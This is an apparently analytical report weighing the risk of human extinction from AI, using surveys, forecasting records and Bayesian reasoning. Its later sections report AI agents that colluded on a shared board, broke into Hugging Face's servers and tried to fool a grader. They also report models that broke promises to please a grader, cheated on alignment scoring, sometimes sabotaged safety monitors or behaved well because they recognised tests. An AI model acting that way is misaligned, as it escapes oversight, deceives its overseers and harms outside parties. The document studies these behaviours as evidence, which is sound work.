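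Suppose the risk starts at 35% and each of these four efforts removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. Together they reduce it to about 23%, and if one fails, the other three still help. But if the risk starts at 95%, the same four efforts reduce it only to 62%. A set of modest measures therefore makes most sense to somebody who already rejects the premise that humanity is likely to die. Some of the measures could also backfire. Standards might slow only the companies that were already careful, and a careful company that joins the race may speed it up.

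In the playbook's most ambitious form, the United States might impose safety standards on other countries through sanctions or even cyberattacks. That would be major political change by most definitions, even without a treaty. Unlike MIRI, people who favour the playbook consider such action helpful but not essential.

Paul Christiano, whose thinking influenced this approach, has become more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. Christiano wants them to pause work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI until security and alignment have caught up. His figure is at the premise's threshold, although a disaster might not kill everyone.

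Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Several weak approaches might still do well together. If two methods each had a 40% chance of working and would fail for unrelated reasons, there would be a 64% chance that at least one worked, but the second would add almost nothing if both would fail for the same reason. Christiano hopes that AIs will solve the problem themselves during an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid progress in which AIs build better AIs. Relying on this would leave much to luck at the most dangerous time.

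### Slower or more limited change

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, identifies three forecasts that many people in AI safety share: that AIs will do most of the work of building better AIs within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. A sceptic can accept the direction of each forecast and still expect the changes to take much longer.

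The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor especially doubt that the world will change so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factories had to change their layouts and working practices to benefit. Inventing a method is also much quicker than making it reliable where mistakes do serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself to play chess in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

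If AI spreads this slowly, people have time to notice failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when asked to get them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. They think people can stay in control through familiar methods, such as audits, automatic shutdowns when a system crosses a safety limit, and giving each system access only to what it needs. They say this "does not require drastic policy interventions". They see deception by AI as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it.

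They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and research could establish whether it is. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on course either to hit or to miss, and further measurements settled which. The comparison is a good reason to do the research, but it isn't reassuring, because research could also reveal that the risk from misaligned AI is very high.

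Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability of disaster, but they describe slow and manageable change as the median outcome. That is enough to reject the premise that humanity is likely to die from AI without major political change, but it is also compatible with a 20% risk of disaster. Their analysis leaves out military AI, which could be an important exception because armies at war may not wait for proof that it is reliable.

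They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because this would concentrate power and deprive defenders of useful tools. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks, for instance by strengthening cybersecurity. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. So even this less drastic alternative to a ban needs more political will than governments have shown.

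Their weakest assumption is that the danger comes mainly from using AI, and much less from developing it. Christiano argues in the interview with Patel that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have skills that left people very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, slow adoption of AI by hospitals and factories would hardly matter.

### How the slower forecasts have fared

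Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, says these predictions are already false or likely to become so soon. The persuasion prediction is hard to test because experimenters seldom ask people to give up much. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think charitable donations are strong evidence, since people often give to charity anyway. The critique says they are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035.

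Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever better AIs. In another 2026 piece, responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI now does, he denies that such a break is close. Many companies now use AI to write nearly all their code, but they still need software engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the parts of a job that nobody can specify precisely, which would also keep them in control.

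He makes an exception for a fully closed loop, in which AIs improve themselves without people. Human control could break down there, and he suggests that regulators focus on such loops instead of limiting computing power. If companies are likely to close the loop unless a law stops them, his reassurance depends on political action, which brings him closer to the people he disagrees with. However, a law against closed loops would be much narrower than a ban on superintelligence.

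AIs could be close to recursive self-improvement despite their uneven abilities. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AIs are still worse than humans at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but it can't do the job of Patel's video editor. Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. Like mathematics, AI research has many measures of success that a computer can check, so AIs might become excellent at it while remaining poor at most other jobs. Their discoveries could then improve AI's other abilities.

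Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, in November 2026. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Their estimates differ largely because they disagree about whether AIs could keep making rapid progress with a fixed supply of computer chips and roughly fixed data, just by finding better ways to use them. Kokotajlo thinks they probably could, while Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident of that.

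Neither number is a p(doom). When Patel said Kokotajlo believed AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Erdil's 20% is the chance of an explosion in the next few years only, and people might survive one. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how well much more powerful AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. But both thought the world needed a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if safety might depend on a global treaty.

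Erdil now forecasts faster progress than he used to. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he expected that by about 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker can. His median for full automation is now 2040, although the two milestones aren't quite the same. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he had already admitted being too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. His record is some reason to expect further revisions in the same direction, but computers can check answers more easily in mathematics than in most areas, so success there may not carry over to everything else.

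If Erdil's median is right, people have about fourteen years before full automation in which to solve alignment or build institutions that can contain a failure. Kokotajlo thinks AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027.

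## What do surveys and forecasting records show?

Most AI researchers and forecasters who have answered surveys put the risk of extinction far below 50%. But nearly all of them gave overall estimates, which include whatever they expect governments to do, while the premise is about p0, the risk if governments don't act. Their answers are therefore weaker evidence against the premise than they seem. The only people in these studies who were asked for something close to p0 were the audience of a book talk.

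### AI researchers in 2023

The best evidence about AI researchers is three years old. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. All of them had published in one of six leading AI venues. Each person received one of three questions at random. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second asked about the same outcome if it came from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a deadline of 100 years. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

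| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | People asked | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a fairly small minority gave very high numbers. Nearly all respondents also answered a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median chance they gave of an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example, was 5%. Only one in ten gave 25% or more, so at most a tenth thought such an outcome probable.

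Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American disputed that reading in the title of its article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey questions also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey (2025) that nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other outcomes.

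Replies from people already worried about AI can't explain the result, although another common complaint is that such people were more likely to respond. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, but the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

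The numbers are still rough. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second question's median should have been lower than the first's, but it was twice as high. Wording had a far larger effect in another study, in which college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that somebody who meant 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair defence of 5% as a measure of what respondents believed, but it doesn't show that they had good reasons for believing it.

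AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. It still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and they had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026. Researchers' views may have changed since 2023.

### Experts and superforecasters

AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. Superforecasters have that training and a record of accurate predictions about world events, but they usually know less about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk. It put them in teams and offered prizes for accuracy, hoping that the two groups would learn from each other and their estimates would converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't.

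According to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, the median AI expert at 3%, and the median specialist in existential risk at 4.75%. The superforecasters were also less worried about other dangers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary, gives their median for extinction from any cause as 1%, against 6% for the experts. So part of the gap reflects a difference in how the two groups think about disasters in general.

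In a follow-up study, the institute tried to find out why people disagreed. It asked 22 people, some worried and some sceptical, to discuss AI risk at length and look for evidence that would change their minds. By the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030, but they expected the answer to even one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many sceptics, then, thought that AI could cause a disaster, but not for a long time.

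The institute's newer panel separates the speed of AI progress from its consequences. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June 2026. Its question was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

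| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An AI that killed everyone within five years would count as such a catastrophe, so these experts should put the chance of sudden extinction no higher than this, and probably well below it.

Combining the two rows into one overall estimate would require a probability for each scenario. The panellists instead forecast what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched events. Their forecast was 23%, which an early report from the panel described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the mistake in comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

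The scenarios also don't cover politics, so a forecaster could assume rapid progress and still expect governments to step in. Some did, predicting in their written comments that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a tenth of humanity died. The 10% in the table is therefore an estimate of the risk with rapid progress and whatever political response the forecaster expects, so it may be lower than p0.

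### A question about unimpeded AI

In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated the event and put objections to him. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports their answers.

The main question was the first one from the 2023 survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose from seven ranges. The median answer was 40–60% beforehand and 60–80% afterwards. The midpoint of the first range is ten times the researchers' 5%.

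Some of that difference must come from the audience, since people who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusually likely to be worried already. In the same study, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A 2023 poll of American voters, with identical wording, found 70% agreement, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates found about 40%. Opinion may have shifted between those dates, but the wording can't explain the differences.

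The talk also changed some people's estimates. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts find the argument weak. Newcomers may have learned something important, or may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

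The added instruction probably raised the estimates too. Respondents who expected governments to restrain AI companies had to set that expectation aside, so the question measured something much closer to p0 than the 2023 survey did. But both the audience and the wording differed from the 2023 survey's, so these results can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by giving the instruction to a random half of the respondents in a large survey.

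MIT and the University of Queensland came close to this report's question in another way when they surveyed 272 experts about harm between 2025 and 2030 "under the current business path", in the words of a chart published by Axios. The experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% from false information. These figures can't refer to anything near extinction, since the median expert on the forecasting panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% or less.

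No large group of researchers or superforecasters in these studies estimated the extinction risk without political change. But a researcher who puts the overall risk at 5% and the risk without major political change (p0) above 50% must think such change is more than 90% likely. The forecasting panel gave only a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of even one AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An international ban is a far bigger step, so the typical respondent in 2023 very probably did not put p0 above 50%.

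### Numbers without a method

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger estimated a chance of over 10% that AI will kill all humans within the next decade, which caused more alarm in September 2026 than any survey did. His forecast is more precise than most because it specifies both the outcome and the period. It is also higher than the forecasts of the institute's expert panel, whose median member gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress.

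We still can't tell from his post whether he holds the premise. "Over 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, he didn't say what he expected governments to do, and his estimate covers only ten years. A constant 10% risk per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, but the risk is unlikely to be constant and may be concentrated in the years around the first superintelligence.

Other well-known people disagree widely about the chance of doom from AI. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put it at 10–25%. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and prominent sceptic, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

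Critics think such numbers are close to worthless. Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like, when nobody will be around to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, contrasts Hubinger with epidemiologists during the pandemic, who had earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms to work from. Many people hear "10%" from a senior scientist and assume somebody calculated it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many experts' hunches only produces another hunch. Shendruk's article also turns Hubinger's decade into a deadline of 2030, which shows how easily these figures change as they spread.

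AI Impacts gives the best reply in its FAQ. It concedes that researchers' guesses are probably unreliable but gives two reasons to collect them. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the survey showed that some researchers were. Second, guessing is unavoidable. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is assuming that the danger is acceptable, even if no minister states a probability.

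We think this reply justifies stating numbers. Two officials who both call the risk "serious" might mean 2% and 60%, and would discover their disagreement only by giving the numbers. The critics' argument also applies to anyone confident that the risk is negligible, since they have no record of past superintelligences to consult either. But the reply doesn't show that any particular number is accurate. A median of 5% is good evidence that many researchers are worried, and much weaker evidence that the risk is 5%.

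Harford's second objection is harder to answer. He retells the story of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kinds of machine would supply it. They could have been exactly right about demand and still have missed laptops and games consoles. An accurate p(doom) could be just as unhelpful to a government, which needs to know how much a given policy would change the risk.

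### Who has been right so far?

Extinction forecasts have no track record, but forecasts of AI progress do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks someone would have done pretty well by expecting the advances these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

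The size of the errors varied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was close on most tests. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected. Some longer-term forecasts have been less accurate. According to Kestin and Soares, AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade sooner than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

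Superforecasters' errors about how fast AI improves don't show that they are just as wrong about whether it will kill everyone, which is a different question. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% estimate of extinction risk came from a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2100 and a 1.9% chance that it then kills everyone. If recent progress convinced them that superintelligence was certain, their estimate would rise fivefold, but only to 1.9%. Raising the probability of superintelligence alone could take their estimate past 50% only if they had originally thought superintelligence less than 1% likely this century.

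This calculation assumes that the speed of progress doesn't affect how dangerous a superintelligence would be. Both optimists and pessimists on the institute's forecasting panel said that it does, because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Even so, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 reached only 10% in the rapid scenario. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

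Todd's findings count more heavily against sceptics who were calm mainly because they thought dangerous AI was far away. The follow-up to the tournament suggests that there were many of them. They should raise their estimates for this century considerably, although the thousand-year outcomes they thought 30% likely included much besides extinction. Both sets of low numbers may also have a common cause. Superforecasters forecast politics well partly by assuming that dramatic change is rare, and if that habit misled them about AI progress, it may be misleading them about extinction. This is a reason to give less weight to 0.38%, but it doesn't establish which higher figure to adopt.

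A good record of predicting AI progress isn't enough reason to believe someone's predictions about whether a superintelligence would kill people. Company leaders know what their laboratories are working on and help decide when to release it, which helps them a lot in predicting next year's models but not much in predicting that danger.

If humanity survives to 2036, that will do little to settle the disagreement between Hubinger and sceptics. A 10% chance of extinction implies a 90% chance of survival, so survival would favour a 0% forecast over a 10% forecast by a ratio of only 10 to 9.

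Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. The institute's panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. The superforecasters' answers imply about a one in six chance of such an event by 2031, so people will start to learn fairly soon whether superforecasters underestimate the risk of AI accidents. But the participants thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and mistakes in systems such as power grids. An event of that kind would show that AI can do great damage. It would not show that an AI wanted to take over or could succeed.

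## What does the behaviour of current AI systems show?

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so people look to today's AIs for evidence. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers. In October, Google reported that its newest model had not sabotaged its monitors in tests designed to elicit such behaviour. People who hold the premise tend to cite the break-in, while sceptics tend to cite the test results. How much either should change anyone's mind depends on how much more or less likely it would be if the premise were true than if it were false.

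### A worked example

Cara, a hypothetical reader, gives the premise a 20% chance of being true. She thinks a serious escape by AI agents in 2026 is 60% likely if the premise is true and 20% likely if it is false. Out of 100 worlds that fit what she knows, the premise is true in 20, and 12 of those have an escape. It is false in the other 80, and 16 of those have an escape. If she hears of an escape, her estimate should rise to 43%, because the premise is true in 12 of the 28 worlds with an escape. If the year passes without one, her estimate should fall to 11%, because the premise is true in 8 of the other 72 worlds.

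The same calculation is shorter in odds:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the premise is true ÷ its chance if the premise is false)**

Cara's old odds are 1 to 4, or 20%. The escape is three times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false, so her new odds are 3 to 4, which is again 43%. An event that is equally likely whether or not the premise is true should leave her estimate at 20%, however frightening it is.

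Cara also can't expect every outcome to make her more worried. She thinks she has a 28% chance of ending the year at 43% and a 72% chance of ending it at 11%, which averages to the 20% she started with.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed account of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Their account is based on six days at OpenAI, where they could read the agents' written reasoning.

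OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed one another through a shared software store, which they turned into a message board. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

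The AI systems had worked out the answers within hours, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. Their main aim was therefore to learn how the scorer worked and then fool it. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind, and the systems could have got full marks just by handing in the answers.

The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. A few considered alerting a human, but none did. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn about the scorer.

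The incident is some evidence against the hope that other AIs would help people stop a rogue one, because almost every agent that saw the plan joined it. But about 95% of them ran on the same model and many were stuck on impossible tasks, so the incident is weaker evidence about how AIs from rival companies would treat each other.

Other details are less alarming. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found little sign of attempts to deceive humans. The agents also occasionally heeded ethical objections. When one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

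OpenAI calls the episode an "outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. Its figures support the claim about impossible tasks. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT.

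The circumstances in July may have been unusual, but OpenAI also found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

How far this should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Sceptics already knew that models cheat, so cheating alone is only weak evidence for the premise. The scale and the cooperation were harder to foresee. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating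 known six months earlier. That figure is a judgment about how far AIs have come, not the probability of a takeover.

A reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the agents may have just been trying very hard to complete their tasks. We find this partly reassuring, because an AI whose goals are limited to its task has much less reason to kill everyone than one with plans for the whole planet. But the agents still broke into a company. The incident is therefore good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, and much weaker evidence that it produces goals to which humanity is an obstacle.

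The incident is also evidence about how people handle warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the test and to an earlier message board, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI noticed signs of the later attack only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. The premise depends on people missing or mishandling warnings, and here they did both, although OpenAI later shut the main model down.

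The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. They also didn't examine whether the agents in the attack would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

### Pleasing the grader

The Hugging Face agents put enormous effort into satisfying an imagined grader. An experiment published the same month as the attack helps explain why a model might do this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend,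 both lead to the same behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

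The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

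To check whether the later version had simply become better at acting on anything it read, the team repeated the experiment with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code, and with other pairs of authorities. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training. When the documents gave users and OpenAI's leaders opposing preferences, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why.

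This is cleaner evidence than the Hugging Face incident because the experimenters controlled what each copy believed. It supports the claim that training can produce an aim the developers didn't choose. Many people who reject the premise would accept this, since wanting to please a grader is very different from wanting to be rid of humanity. But Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme, such a model might try to seize control of the grading.

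These versions of o3 lacked the safety training that companies give their products, so the results may not apply to those products. The researchers reply that safety training might teach a model only that graders reward honesty in certain situations, without changing its underlying aim. Someone who tested only the late copy that had read that the grader rewards honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have called it trustworthy. The experiment therefore makes every good test result somewhat less reassuring.

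Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### AIs that repair other AIs

Much of the case for optimism rests on using today's AIs to make later ones safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a modest version of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to correct in small, openly available models. The failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For up to two days, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and saw the score.

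The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents knew nothing about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method outperformed them on all seven, after a little over six hours on average. The comparison favoured the AIs, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AIs' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company could run many agents.

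The hopeful plan also needs weaker models to align stronger ones. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. However, Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 against 156 on an index of general capability.

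These results are more likely if alignment is manageable, so they should lower a person's estimate of the risk. They don't lower it much, because in all ten failures the agents had a score showing whether they were succeeding. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about failures that don't show up in any score, such as an AI that behaves well until it can win. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that where good work is hard to recognise, AI-run research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AIs notice. Developers would then go ahead with a dangerous system in the sincere belief that it was safe, even if no AI had sabotaged the research.

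Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such research. They also didn't test whether the repairs survive lengthy further training on other tasks. Here too, some AIs tried to satisfy the scorer without doing the work. The researchers caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, though none of these attempts produced a winning method.

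### Good conduct in tests and in use

Researchers can test whether a model would turn against its supervisors by giving it the opportunity. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, which describes work on earlier Google models, calls these tests honeypots, after the decoy systems that security experts use to catch hackers. The model gets ordinary-looking work on real safety-research code, and the work includes a chance to disable a safeguard, which a well-aligned model would have no reason to do.

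*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Earlier Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs in *Gram* (2026), a set of 17 scenarios that gave them a motive for sabotage. Many of those cases came from "overeagerness", which resembles the innocent explanation of the Hugging Face attack. The tests were different, so the results don't prove that Google's models are improving.

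Other developers' models don't show steady improvement either. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the company's Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 didn't appear to have the same problem. The institute also warns that models may behave well partly because they recognise they are being tested.

Cara can quantify that warning, again starting from 20%. She might think a clean result like Argon's is 95% likely if the premise is false and 80% likely if it is true, since a dangerous model would often recognise the test. Her estimate should then fall to about 17%. If Argon had sabotaged its monitors, which she thought 5% likely if the premise is false and 20% likely if it is true, her estimate should have risen to 50%. A test that nearly every model passes provides little reassurance, but it is still worth running because a failure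 would be so informative.

Much the same applies to everyday use, where current AIs, as Patel puts it, "by and large, seem to be pretty nice". Companies train their products to be pleasant and have strong reasons not to sell unpleasant ones, so users would mostly meet nice AIs whether or not the premise were true. But anyone who once thought training couldn't produce even this much decency should now be more optimistic.

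For the same reason, the hundredfold difference OpenAI measured is reassuring about products. But the most capable systems usually exist inside a company before anyone else can use them, and the model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Can good conduct count against the premise?

Yudkowsky's "one chance" argument implies that good behaviour in weak AI systems predicts little about systems that could defeat humanity. Critics answer that his theory isn't being tested if bad behaviour counts as confirmation and good behaviour is treated as consistent with it.

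Cara's calculation shows that the critics are right about pessimists who treat good conduct as no evidence at all. Pessimists may treat bad conduct as strong evidence and good conduct as weak evidence, as Cara does with the sabotage tests. But if an attack like the one on Hugging Face raises their estimate, each month without one should lower it at least a little. Someone whose estimate has only ever gone up has probably either made a mistake or had a long run of bad news.

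Pessimists can give a reason for the imbalance. If developers can't keep today's models from cheating, they are unlikely to control much cleverer ones, whereas success with today's models might not last. That seems broadly right, except that some failures come from a lack of ability. The Hugging Face agents might never have attacked anyone if they had understood how OpenAI was scoring them. A more capable model might make fewer such mistakes, though it would also be better at carrying out the attack.

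The rule applies equally to optimists. Someone who counts polite chatbots as proof that alignment is easy, but dismisses the July attack as a bug in one company's test, has also ensured that no evidence could count against their view. The rule applies to campaigners who treat the attack as conclusive, too. *Do not accept*, a campaign website, presents it under the heading that AIs "are already escaping our control", but includes nothing there about how likely such an attack would be if the danger were modest.

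Both sides could commit themselves in advance by saying which results would change their minds. Some suitable experiments are extensions of work that researchers have already done:

| Experiment | Result that should raise estimates | Result that should lower them |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the reward-seeking study on newer models after full safety training | The gap stays large or grows | The gap shrinks with each generation |
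| Correct a model's failures automatically, then train it at length on other tasks | The failures return | The corrections last |
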